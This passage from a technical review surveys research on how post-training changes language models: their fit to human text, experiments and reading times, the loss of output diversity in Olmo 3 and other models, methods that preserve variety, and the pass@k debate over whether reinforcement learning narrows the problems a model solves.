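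Much of the loss on web text in this experiment therefore looks like a changed default. A model trained on abstracts starts by predicting another abstract, so its first few predictions are poor when the text is a recipe. Most of this bias disappears as the model processes more of the recipe, although a weaker bias continued to the end of the documents. The small share of the loss attributed to facts needs some caution, because only some of the words in a document depend on specific knowledge, and a model could forget many facts without much effect on its average loss.

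Li and colleagues' RLHF models still predicted the target text less well than base models did after training on it. RLHF may therefore have changed more than the models' expectations about topic and style, since models learn such expectations quickly and a little further training on web pages should have restored them.

### Predicting what people do in experiments

Perplexity on documents reflects many kinds of prediction, including spelling, grammar and page layout. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower ability, predicting people's decisions. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains text transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses.

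In one of these experiments, a participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones. The transcript contains the instructions, every string and every key press. A model processes the whole transcript, but only its probabilities for the participant's responses count towards its loss.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, using participants they had set aside for testing. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. They report the average difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual values:

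| Type of post-trained model | Average disadvantage against its base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision (also processes images) | 0.07 |

These effects are small, since by a common convention even d = 0.2 counts as small. If the losses follow bell curves of equal width, d = 0.14 means that a random loss from the reasoning model is higher than a random loss from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The finding is notable because it holds across model families, sizes and types of training. A post-trained model can still predict most human responses about as well as its base model.

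The effect sizes also can't be converted directly into perplexity, because they depend on how much the losses vary within each experiment. The same increase in loss gives a smaller d when some participants are much harder to predict than others.

The gap between base and post-trained models has grown in newer models. The average disadvantage of instruction-tuned Qwen models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved over the same generations. One might have expected the gap to shrink, because midtraining should bring recent base models closer to their post-trained versions. Binz and colleagues attribute the growth to changes in post-training, but they didn't vary the training, so they can't tell which changes caused it.

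Post-training reduced prediction accuracy in every domain tested, most of all in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The drop in reasoning may occur because people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable errors, while developers train reasoning models to give correct answers. A model that has learned to avoid a common fallacy may no longer predict that people will commit it. Most users would accept that loss, but it would be a problem for psychologists who want to simulate participants.

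Adding personal details to the prompt didn't improve predictions. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview that gave facts such as the participant's age, nationality and education. The effect on prediction ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02, for base and instruction-tuned models alike. It was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behavior.

Further training can also improve a model's predictions of human behavior, even on new tasks. Researchers fine-tuned the language model Centaur on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training set, it predicted responses better by an average of d = 0.28, twice the loss for reasoning models. The standard error was 0.10, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. This result doesn't show that one model can be both an excellent assistant and an excellent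 predictor, because Centaur's training rewarded only prediction.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a more mixed pattern in strategic games. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. For each decision, they recorded the probability each model gave to an option such as accepting an offer, then measured how well these probabilities correlated with the players' choices.

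After the researchers excluded cases where the models gave unusable or very poor predictions, 235 comparisons remained, about half of the possible number. The base model won 213 of them, a ratio of almost ten to one. This shows a consistent advantage but does not measure its size, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

The result reversed when there was no history of play. Post-trained models beat base models by about four to one on games played only once, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also better predicted the first round of the repeated games. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and people's choices were often fairly close to it too. Over many rounds, people retaliate, forgive and build reputations, and the base models predicted this better.

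Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to act. That fits both results, though they didn't test it by changing the training data. Their lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choice, but the two tests measure different things. In the lottery test, models predicted the share of people who chose each option, with no record of earlier choices, while Psych-201 tests predictions of individuals' behaviour over whole sessions.

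### Reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Psycholinguists therefore use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. The usual measure is surprisal, which is the model's log loss on the word. Psycholinguists test how much adding surprisal improves a statistical model of reading times that already includes word length and frequency.

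Kuribayashi and colleagues tested how well 26 models predicted two sets of human reading data. Post-training had no consistent effect. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 10.3 to 9.0 on one dataset but rose from 6.4 to 7.1 on the other, while Falcon 7B improved on both. The GPT-3.5 models mostly did worse than the GPT-3 model. The researchers suspected that RLHF might do more harm than SFT, but they had too few models to check, and the model families differed in many other ways.

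Reading times are an awkward measure of breadth because models that predict text better often fit reading times worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…?*, found this trend in 13 base models of different sizes. The larger models predicted text better but underestimated how long people spend on names. They had probably memorised many sequences that an ordinary reader hasn't, so they could easily predict names that slow a reader down.

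Kuribayashi and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting text without giving them the closer fit to human reading times that usually accompanies higher perplexity. They drew a trend line between perplexity and fit for base models, and 32 of 34 results for post-trained models fell below it.

### Overconfidence and prompt format

A model's perplexity can rise even if it still ranks the possible next words correctly. Suppose people continue a sentence with one of three words, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a base model has learned these proportions exactly. Its perplexity is 2.45. If post-training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the model assigns the words probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%. Its perplexity rises to 2.77, although the order is unchanged. The model would have lost no information, because taking square roots and rescaling would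 restore the original probabilities.

RLHF models become very confident, at least about their own text. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the most likely next token. It was close to 0.9 when RLHF models continued their own text, and well below 0.7 for base models on both their own text and human text. But RLHF models were far less confident on human text than on their own, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain their poor predictions of human text.

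A guessing game is a better test because it uses only how the model ranks its predictions. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 models narrative passages with the last word removed and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. The base 7-billion-parameter model made 7.6 wrong guesses on average, and the RLHF version made 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6.

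Post-training had therefore changed how the model ranked words as well as its confidence. The larger RLHF model still ranked the exact word first almost as often as its base model did, 66.5% of the time against 67.6%. At that size, most of the damage was apparently to the ranking of less likely words, which matters more for predicting unusual writing than for answering questions.

Binz and colleagues checked for overconfidence by counting how often a model's most likely response matched the participant's. Sharper probabilities alone would leave this accuracy unchanged. The post-trained models were less accurate, so overconfidence can't be the only cause, though it could still explain part of the difference in log loss. A more precise test would adjust each model's confidence on one set of human text and measure how much of the difference remained on another.

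Part of the measured loss could also come from testing chat models with plain-text prompts. Developers train these models on conversations with special markers around each message, so text without the markers may be unfamiliar, whereas base models have mostly processed plain documents.

The evidence suggests that format explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Binz and colleagues used plain transcripts for their main results because instruction-tuned models predicted people even worse with their usual chat markers. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the base models' advantage fell from 9.7:1 to 5:1 when both models received plain text. It was 5.3:1 when both received the chat format, even though the base models had not been trained on it.

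Telling the models what to do also made little difference. When Shapira and colleagues asked models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, base models predicted better than post-trained ones in 105 of 108 comparisons. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that asking post-trained models to complete sentences with simple grammar sometimes improved their fit to reading times, but the prompted models still fell below the base models' trend line in 448 of 468 results.

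These prompts were mostly short instructions, so a better prompt might still recover some of the missing ability. That explanation is harder to apply to the Psych-201 transcripts, because a long session already contains dozens of examples of how the participant responds, and post-trained models still predicted the next response less well.

### How models' own writing compares with human prose

A model that predicts human text less well may also write text that looks less human. Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 models 80 questions, such as how Python differs from JavaScript, and collected 100 answers to each. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and RLHF models used a similar variety of short phrases. The most common ten-token sequence still appeared in about 60% of the RLHF model's answers to a question, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of its answers shared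 a 25-token sequence, roughly a sentence.

The researchers lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare proteins. The RLHF answers overlapped throughout, especially at the beginning and end, and the shared passages came in the same order. The base model's answers shared no such structure. This fits the researchers' view that anchor spans serve as an outline, although repetition alone can't show that a model plans ahead.

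Li and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from the internal activity of Llama 2 7B. The base model's activity predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activity predicted the base model's text. They took this as a sign that RLHF had concentrated the model on a subset of what the base model can write. That may be right, but the test doesn't establish it, because RLHF text is more repetitive and so should be easier for almost any model to predict than base-model text.

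Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared human and model writing in newer systems. Each model received the beginning of a published short story and wrote the next sentence. Sui then used the same model to score its own sentence and the author's. The table shows the author's log loss divided by the model's for stories from *The New Yorker*, so 3 means that the author's sentence was three times as surprising:

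| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

For most models, human fiction was much more surprising relative to the model's own writing after post-training than before. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small hardly changed, so post-training doesn't always cause a large increase. In some families, the increase was smaller in larger models. In OLMo 2, it was 38% at 7 billion parameters and 8% at 32 billion.

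The ratio can't replace a direct measurement of perplexity, because it rises both when a model predicts the author less well and when the model's own sentences become more predictable. Every base model scored above 2, which is puzzling because a model whose probabilities matched human writing should score about 1 under this procedure. The comparison between versions of the same model is therefore more useful than the claim that human fiction is two to four times as surprising as the model's own text. The effect on this measure was not specific to fiction, since eight instruction-tuned models had similar ratios for essays, news and creative writing.

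Studies of grammar and vocabulary also tend to find that base models write more like people than instruction-tuned models do. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises work by Reinhart and colleagues, who gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked for the next 500. Compared with people, instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often, and GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. The base versions of Llama imitated human texts better than the instruction-tuned versions.

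*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human English overall. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well on a dimension of style where most other models failed. The results depended on sampling as well as training. When continuing a text, GPT-3.5-turbo did very well with ordinary random sampling but came second to last when it always chose the most likely token.

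The evidence on vocabulary is less consistent. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a wider range of words and phrases than language models. Earlier research reviewed in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that people used more varied grammar but a less varied vocabulary. Neither comparison isolates the effect of post-training, because base models could already differ from people in the same ways. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* itself compares older base models with newer instruction-tuned models, so changes in pretraining could also contribute to any difference.

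## How varied the outputs of post-trained models are

Researchers usually measure output diversity by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. The result depends heavily on what they compare, since a hundred stories can use different adjectives and still all be about the same lighthouse keeper.

### Measures of diversity

Word-based measures count the different words and short phrases in a set of answers, often correcting for length because longer answers contain more of them. Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

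Researchers can also sort the answers by idea and calculate an effective number of ideas. One formula takes the exponential of the entropy of the ideas' shares, so five equally common ideas give 5. If one idea makes up 80% of the answers and four others make up 5% each, the result is 2.2. Another formula takes the inverse of the probability that two random answers share an idea, which gives 1.5 in the same case. The Vendi score is an effective number calculated from embeddings, so researchers don't have to sort the answers first.

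The choice depends on how people use the model. Someone who samples hundreds of answers may find all five ideas, but someone who samples two will probably see the same idea twice. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count. They trained a classifier to make this judgement, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

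Measures of diversity can also move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by its reasoning version, Think. Think's stories were more varied in wording, with a word-based score of 0.80 against the base model's 0.23, but more similar in meaning, with a semantic diversity of 0.20 against 0.54.

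### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarization, mathematics, coding and fiction. Twelve of the versions descend from the same base model along three branches:

- **Think** went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, then DPO and RLVR.
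- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a broader set of sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers removed the reasoning from Think's outputs and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

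| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss in output variety happened during SFT, with only a little more during DPO. Instruct kept more of its variety through SFT, then lost much of it during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because examples from only two models cover a narrow range of answers.

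The comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT rather than from the base model. Instruct's SFT therefore recovered some diversity that the earlier training had removed, which shows that SFT on broader data can make a narrowed model more varied.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the data matters. They fine-tuned each model on about 200,000 short stories and varied only the number of topics (5, 14 or 48). Models trained on fewer topics wrote about a narrower range of topics, as the theory of SFT predicts.

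The RL-Zero models kept almost all of their diversity, which is more surprising because their training had no KL penalty to stop them from concentrating on the highest-scoring answers. They were probably still far from the optimum, and a checker that accepts many answers does not reward one of them over another. They also solved only 50% to 61% of problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think, so part of the diversity they kept came from different mistakes.

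All of these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the retained percentages might differ at the models' usual settings.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity. They made Think models skip the reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. Without reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered diversity may have come from errors.

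### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model that always solves a problem will usually give more similar answers than one that makes ten different mistakes. To separate this effect of greater accuracy from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.05 among correct ones, a quarter of the drop would be real narrowing and the rest would come from removing wrong answers.

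The share of genuine narrowing was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. It was between 57% and 64% in mathematics, and on two coding tests, MBPP and HumanEval, it was 38% and below 10%. The same training can therefore remove mostly errors in one field but mostly good alternatives in another.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, taking a majority vote over several attempts improves its accuracy less. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were each right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

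Quality and variety diverged most in fiction. Sixteen stories by the base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, meaning they were as varied as 6.9 completely dissimilar stories, while sixteen by Think or Instruct scored about 2.6. Yet a judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons.

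The judge was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which may favor the style of other language models. It also compared only one story from each model at a time, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times. A reader who wants one good story would probably choose the post-trained model, but an editor filling an anthology also needs the stories to differ from one another.

### Random numbers, games and poems

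Some tasks require variety by definition. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The post-trained models strongly favored 7, and Meta's version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were far closer to uniform. Post-training had amplified an existing bias toward 7, which people share.

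When asked for ten numbers in a row, post-trained models used the numbers more evenly than base models did, but their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which a fair random process produces only about once in 650 attempts. The base models' sequences usually contained three repeats, as random sequences do.

West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program with access to the model's probabilities for its next move, and it always played the best reply to the likeliest one. A predictable player therefore loses. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models:

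| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | +71 |
| Base model | −15 | +51 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21 | +6 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The opponent found the base model in about a quarter of the hide-and-seek rounds and Llama-Instruct in more than two thirds. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

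These results bear on whether post-training only changes a model's default behavior. The prompt asked for equally likely numbers, but most of Llama-Instruct's answers were still 7, so a plain request was not enough to restore the base model's behavior. The results matter less in practice, because few real opponents can see a model's probabilities and an agent that needs a random number can run code to get one.

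To test creativity, West and Potts asked the large models for four-line poems on everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness or their own preference in separate tasks. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and never the most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem in one contest, and two post-trained models did so in the other three. Preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which suggests why training on people's preferences could make poems more pleasant and less original. The study is small, with five poems per model in each contest, and a winning poem is weak evidence of what a model typically writes.

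### Larger models can be less varied

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 post-trained models and found that larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.7 distinct answers at 2 billion parameters, 3.3 at 9 billion and 3.0 at 27 billion. Llama 3's average fell from 6.7 at 1 billion parameters to 3.2 at 405 billion. Eight of the researchers also answered a set of 100 prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though they all worked or studied at the same university.

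Varied outputs from a small model can be of little use. When Zhang and colleagues combined novelty and quality in a score out of 10, the smallest Llama model, at 2.8, fell below the largest, at 3.4. But the smallest Gemma model still scored higher than the largest, at 4.6 compared with 3.8.

This study didn't include base models, so it couldn't show whether size or post-training was responsible. Springer and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from under 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes. As model size increased, stories became more varied for the base models but less varied for the instruction-tuned ones. Asking for several different stories in one reply made the instruction-tuned models'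 stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories.

They suggest that a larger model fits a narrow set of examples more closely. In their own training runs, models that fitted the post-training data better were less diverse, and training on more examples also reduced diversity. But when they trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters with the same procedure, story diversity after SFT was nearly constant at 6.9, 6.6 and 6.9. Diversity clearly declines with size only in the released model families, whose developers may have post-trained large and small models differently.

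### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that consulting several models restores less variety than one might hope, because different models often give similar answers. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from every model they tested. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page.

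Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their comparison, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed that. They reanalysed many of the original answers and found that even answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic and format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some convergence, but much less than the original comparison implied.

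The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute its description of the answers as two clusters, rivers and weavers, but when they counted the original answers, they found even more concentration on one idea, with 90% comparing time to a river and 3% to weaving. They note that people have used the river metaphor since antiquity, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers for comparison. The similarity between models also can't be attributed to post-training alone, because models share much of their pretraining text.

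Post-trained models still produce rare alternatives. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 such models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one family opened almost 17% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model also rhymed at least 3,794 different words. The most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of the vocabulary counted across each model's poems, compared with 25% in a collection of published poetry. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the human collection had only 1,442 poems, so its vocabulary was smaller and 1% of it was fewer words.

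A change in the model's default output explains this pattern better than a loss of ability does. A model that almost always opens its poems with twilight may still be able to write other openings, but a user would have to sample many poems or ask for something unusual to see them.

### When lower diversity is a fault

A lower diversity score is harmless for a sum, which has one correct answer, and it can be harmless for open questions too. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that one long answer from a post-trained model can cover what several short ones from the base model did. The terms in the title come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's, and Overton pluralism if each answer presents the whole range of reasonable views.

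Lake and colleagues asked Llama 2 models 434 disputed questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words and more often presented both sides. They also resembled one another more, so a standard measure would show a loss of diversity. On a second set of open-ended questions, some information appeared in the base model's answers but not in the chat model's, and GPT-4 rated most of it as unhelpful.

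The argument works for advice and controversies, where a single reply can list several options. It doesn't work for fiction, because a longer story isn't a substitute for five different ones, or for simulated surveys, which need individual respondents with distinct opinions.

Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. This result is hard to interpret because a model would score low whether it gave the same balanced overview every time or always argued for the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

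Some of the base model's measured variety may also come from outputs too poor to use. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By that measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or models trained with SFT alone, although they often scored lower on ordinary diversity measures.

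Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, help to explain why studies disagree about this. They wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and generated 100 answers to each. They then counted the yield, the number of answers that were both valid and different from one another. Averaged over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the results were:

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
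|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

With only a description, fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid, so the instruction-tuned models gave more usable answers. Three examples fixed most of that problem, and the base models then gave about twice as many usable answers as the instruction-tuned models, whose answers were mostly valid but repeated one another. A study that prompts base models poorly will therefore tend to underestimate the useful variety that post-training removes.

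### Training that keeps diversity

The last column of that table comes from Spectrum Tuning, a training method designed to keep outputs both valid and varied. Each training sequence contains a description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a probability distribution, whereas SFT data commonly has a single response per prompt. The loss applies only to the outputs. At the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. At later ones, it can use the earlier outputs to adjust its predictions.

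Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models this way, on data from more than 40 sources, and tested them on sources not used in training. They measured how closely each model's probabilities matched target distributions, most of which came from human responses, such as answers to opinion surveys. Spectrum-tuned models matched the targets better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models in 20 of the 21.

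The same research shows that a model can become worse at adapting to new patterns while keeping its other skills. When models had to learn an unfamiliar pattern from examples, such as one person's opinions, instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2.

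Spectrum-tuned models cannot yet replace chat models. On general benchmarks, they did about as well as their base models and mostly worse than instruction-tuned ones. When people evaluated responses to chat prompts, spectrum tuning raised the yield of usable answers on one set of prompts but did no better than a well-prompted base model on another. Prompts in the second set often asked for a particular length or format, which the models frequently ignored.

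Springer and colleagues try to keep the helpful behavior that SFT teaches and change only how a model chooses what to write about. During pretraining, they insert short tags before passages to describe features such as topic, location and characters. During post-training, the model learns to write good responses to a prompt and tags, but the loss ignores the tags, so the model's choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When it answers a user, it first generates tags and then a response that fits them. In one example, the model generated tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein before writing a story.

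The table gives the diversity of stories, measured by the average entropy of their attributes:

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average scores across knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT at every model size. This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to follow instructions without making its stories so uniform. However, the models were small, and the experiment did not include preference training or reinforcement learning. Developers also can't easily add the method to an existing model, because most of the benefit disappeared when tags were used only in post-training.

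A simpler remedy is to fine-tune on data with the desired variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did. After enough fine-tuning on real responses, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

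Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's matching probability can't differ from the human one by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that predicts people's answers almost perfectly must therefore vary its answers about as much as they do. The reverse isn't true, because a model could repeat itself exactly as often as people do while giving different answers from theirs.

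Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, but a model may earn the reward with strange or irrelevant answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this by rewarding variety only when the answers are good. It also ties the varied behavior to special tokens in the prompt, so the model behaves as usual without them. A developer could include the tokens when a novelist wants varied drafts and omit them when someone needs a single dependable answer about a tax form.

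## Whether reinforcement learning shrinks the set of problems a model can solve

If reinforcement learning makes a model both more reliable and more repetitive, it could raise the score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems the model ever solves. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether RLVR does this, mostly using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

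### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, and drawing only k samples gives a noisy result. They therefore draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Putting c/n in place of p gives 0.44 in this case, and that shortcut is too low on average.

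Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it solves 90 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 10:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% |
| 22 | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 100% | 90% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at 22 attempts because the trained model can no longer solve ten of the problems.

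### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. The programming and visual models had already received other post-training, so those comparisons show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

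The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models caught up or overtook them when given many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Easy tests can't show much of this difference, because versions of Olmo 3 from all stages of training solve 94% to 97% of GSM8K within 16 attempts.

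Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
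| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 training steps, with almost no loss. Over the next 300 steps, the model's score on the competition problems rose 3 points with one attempt per problem but fell more than 4 points with 256 attempts.

The trained models solved few problems that their base models could not. On AIME 2024, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, so they were typical of what it could already write, although this test covered only two problems.

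By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every value of k tested. Post-training can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves when the training data includes solutions from another model.

### Why some solutions disappear

Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR can reinforce only solutions the model already samples. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If every solution fails, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes no reward signal. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts produces a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, compared with more than half for a problem it solves once in ten attempts.

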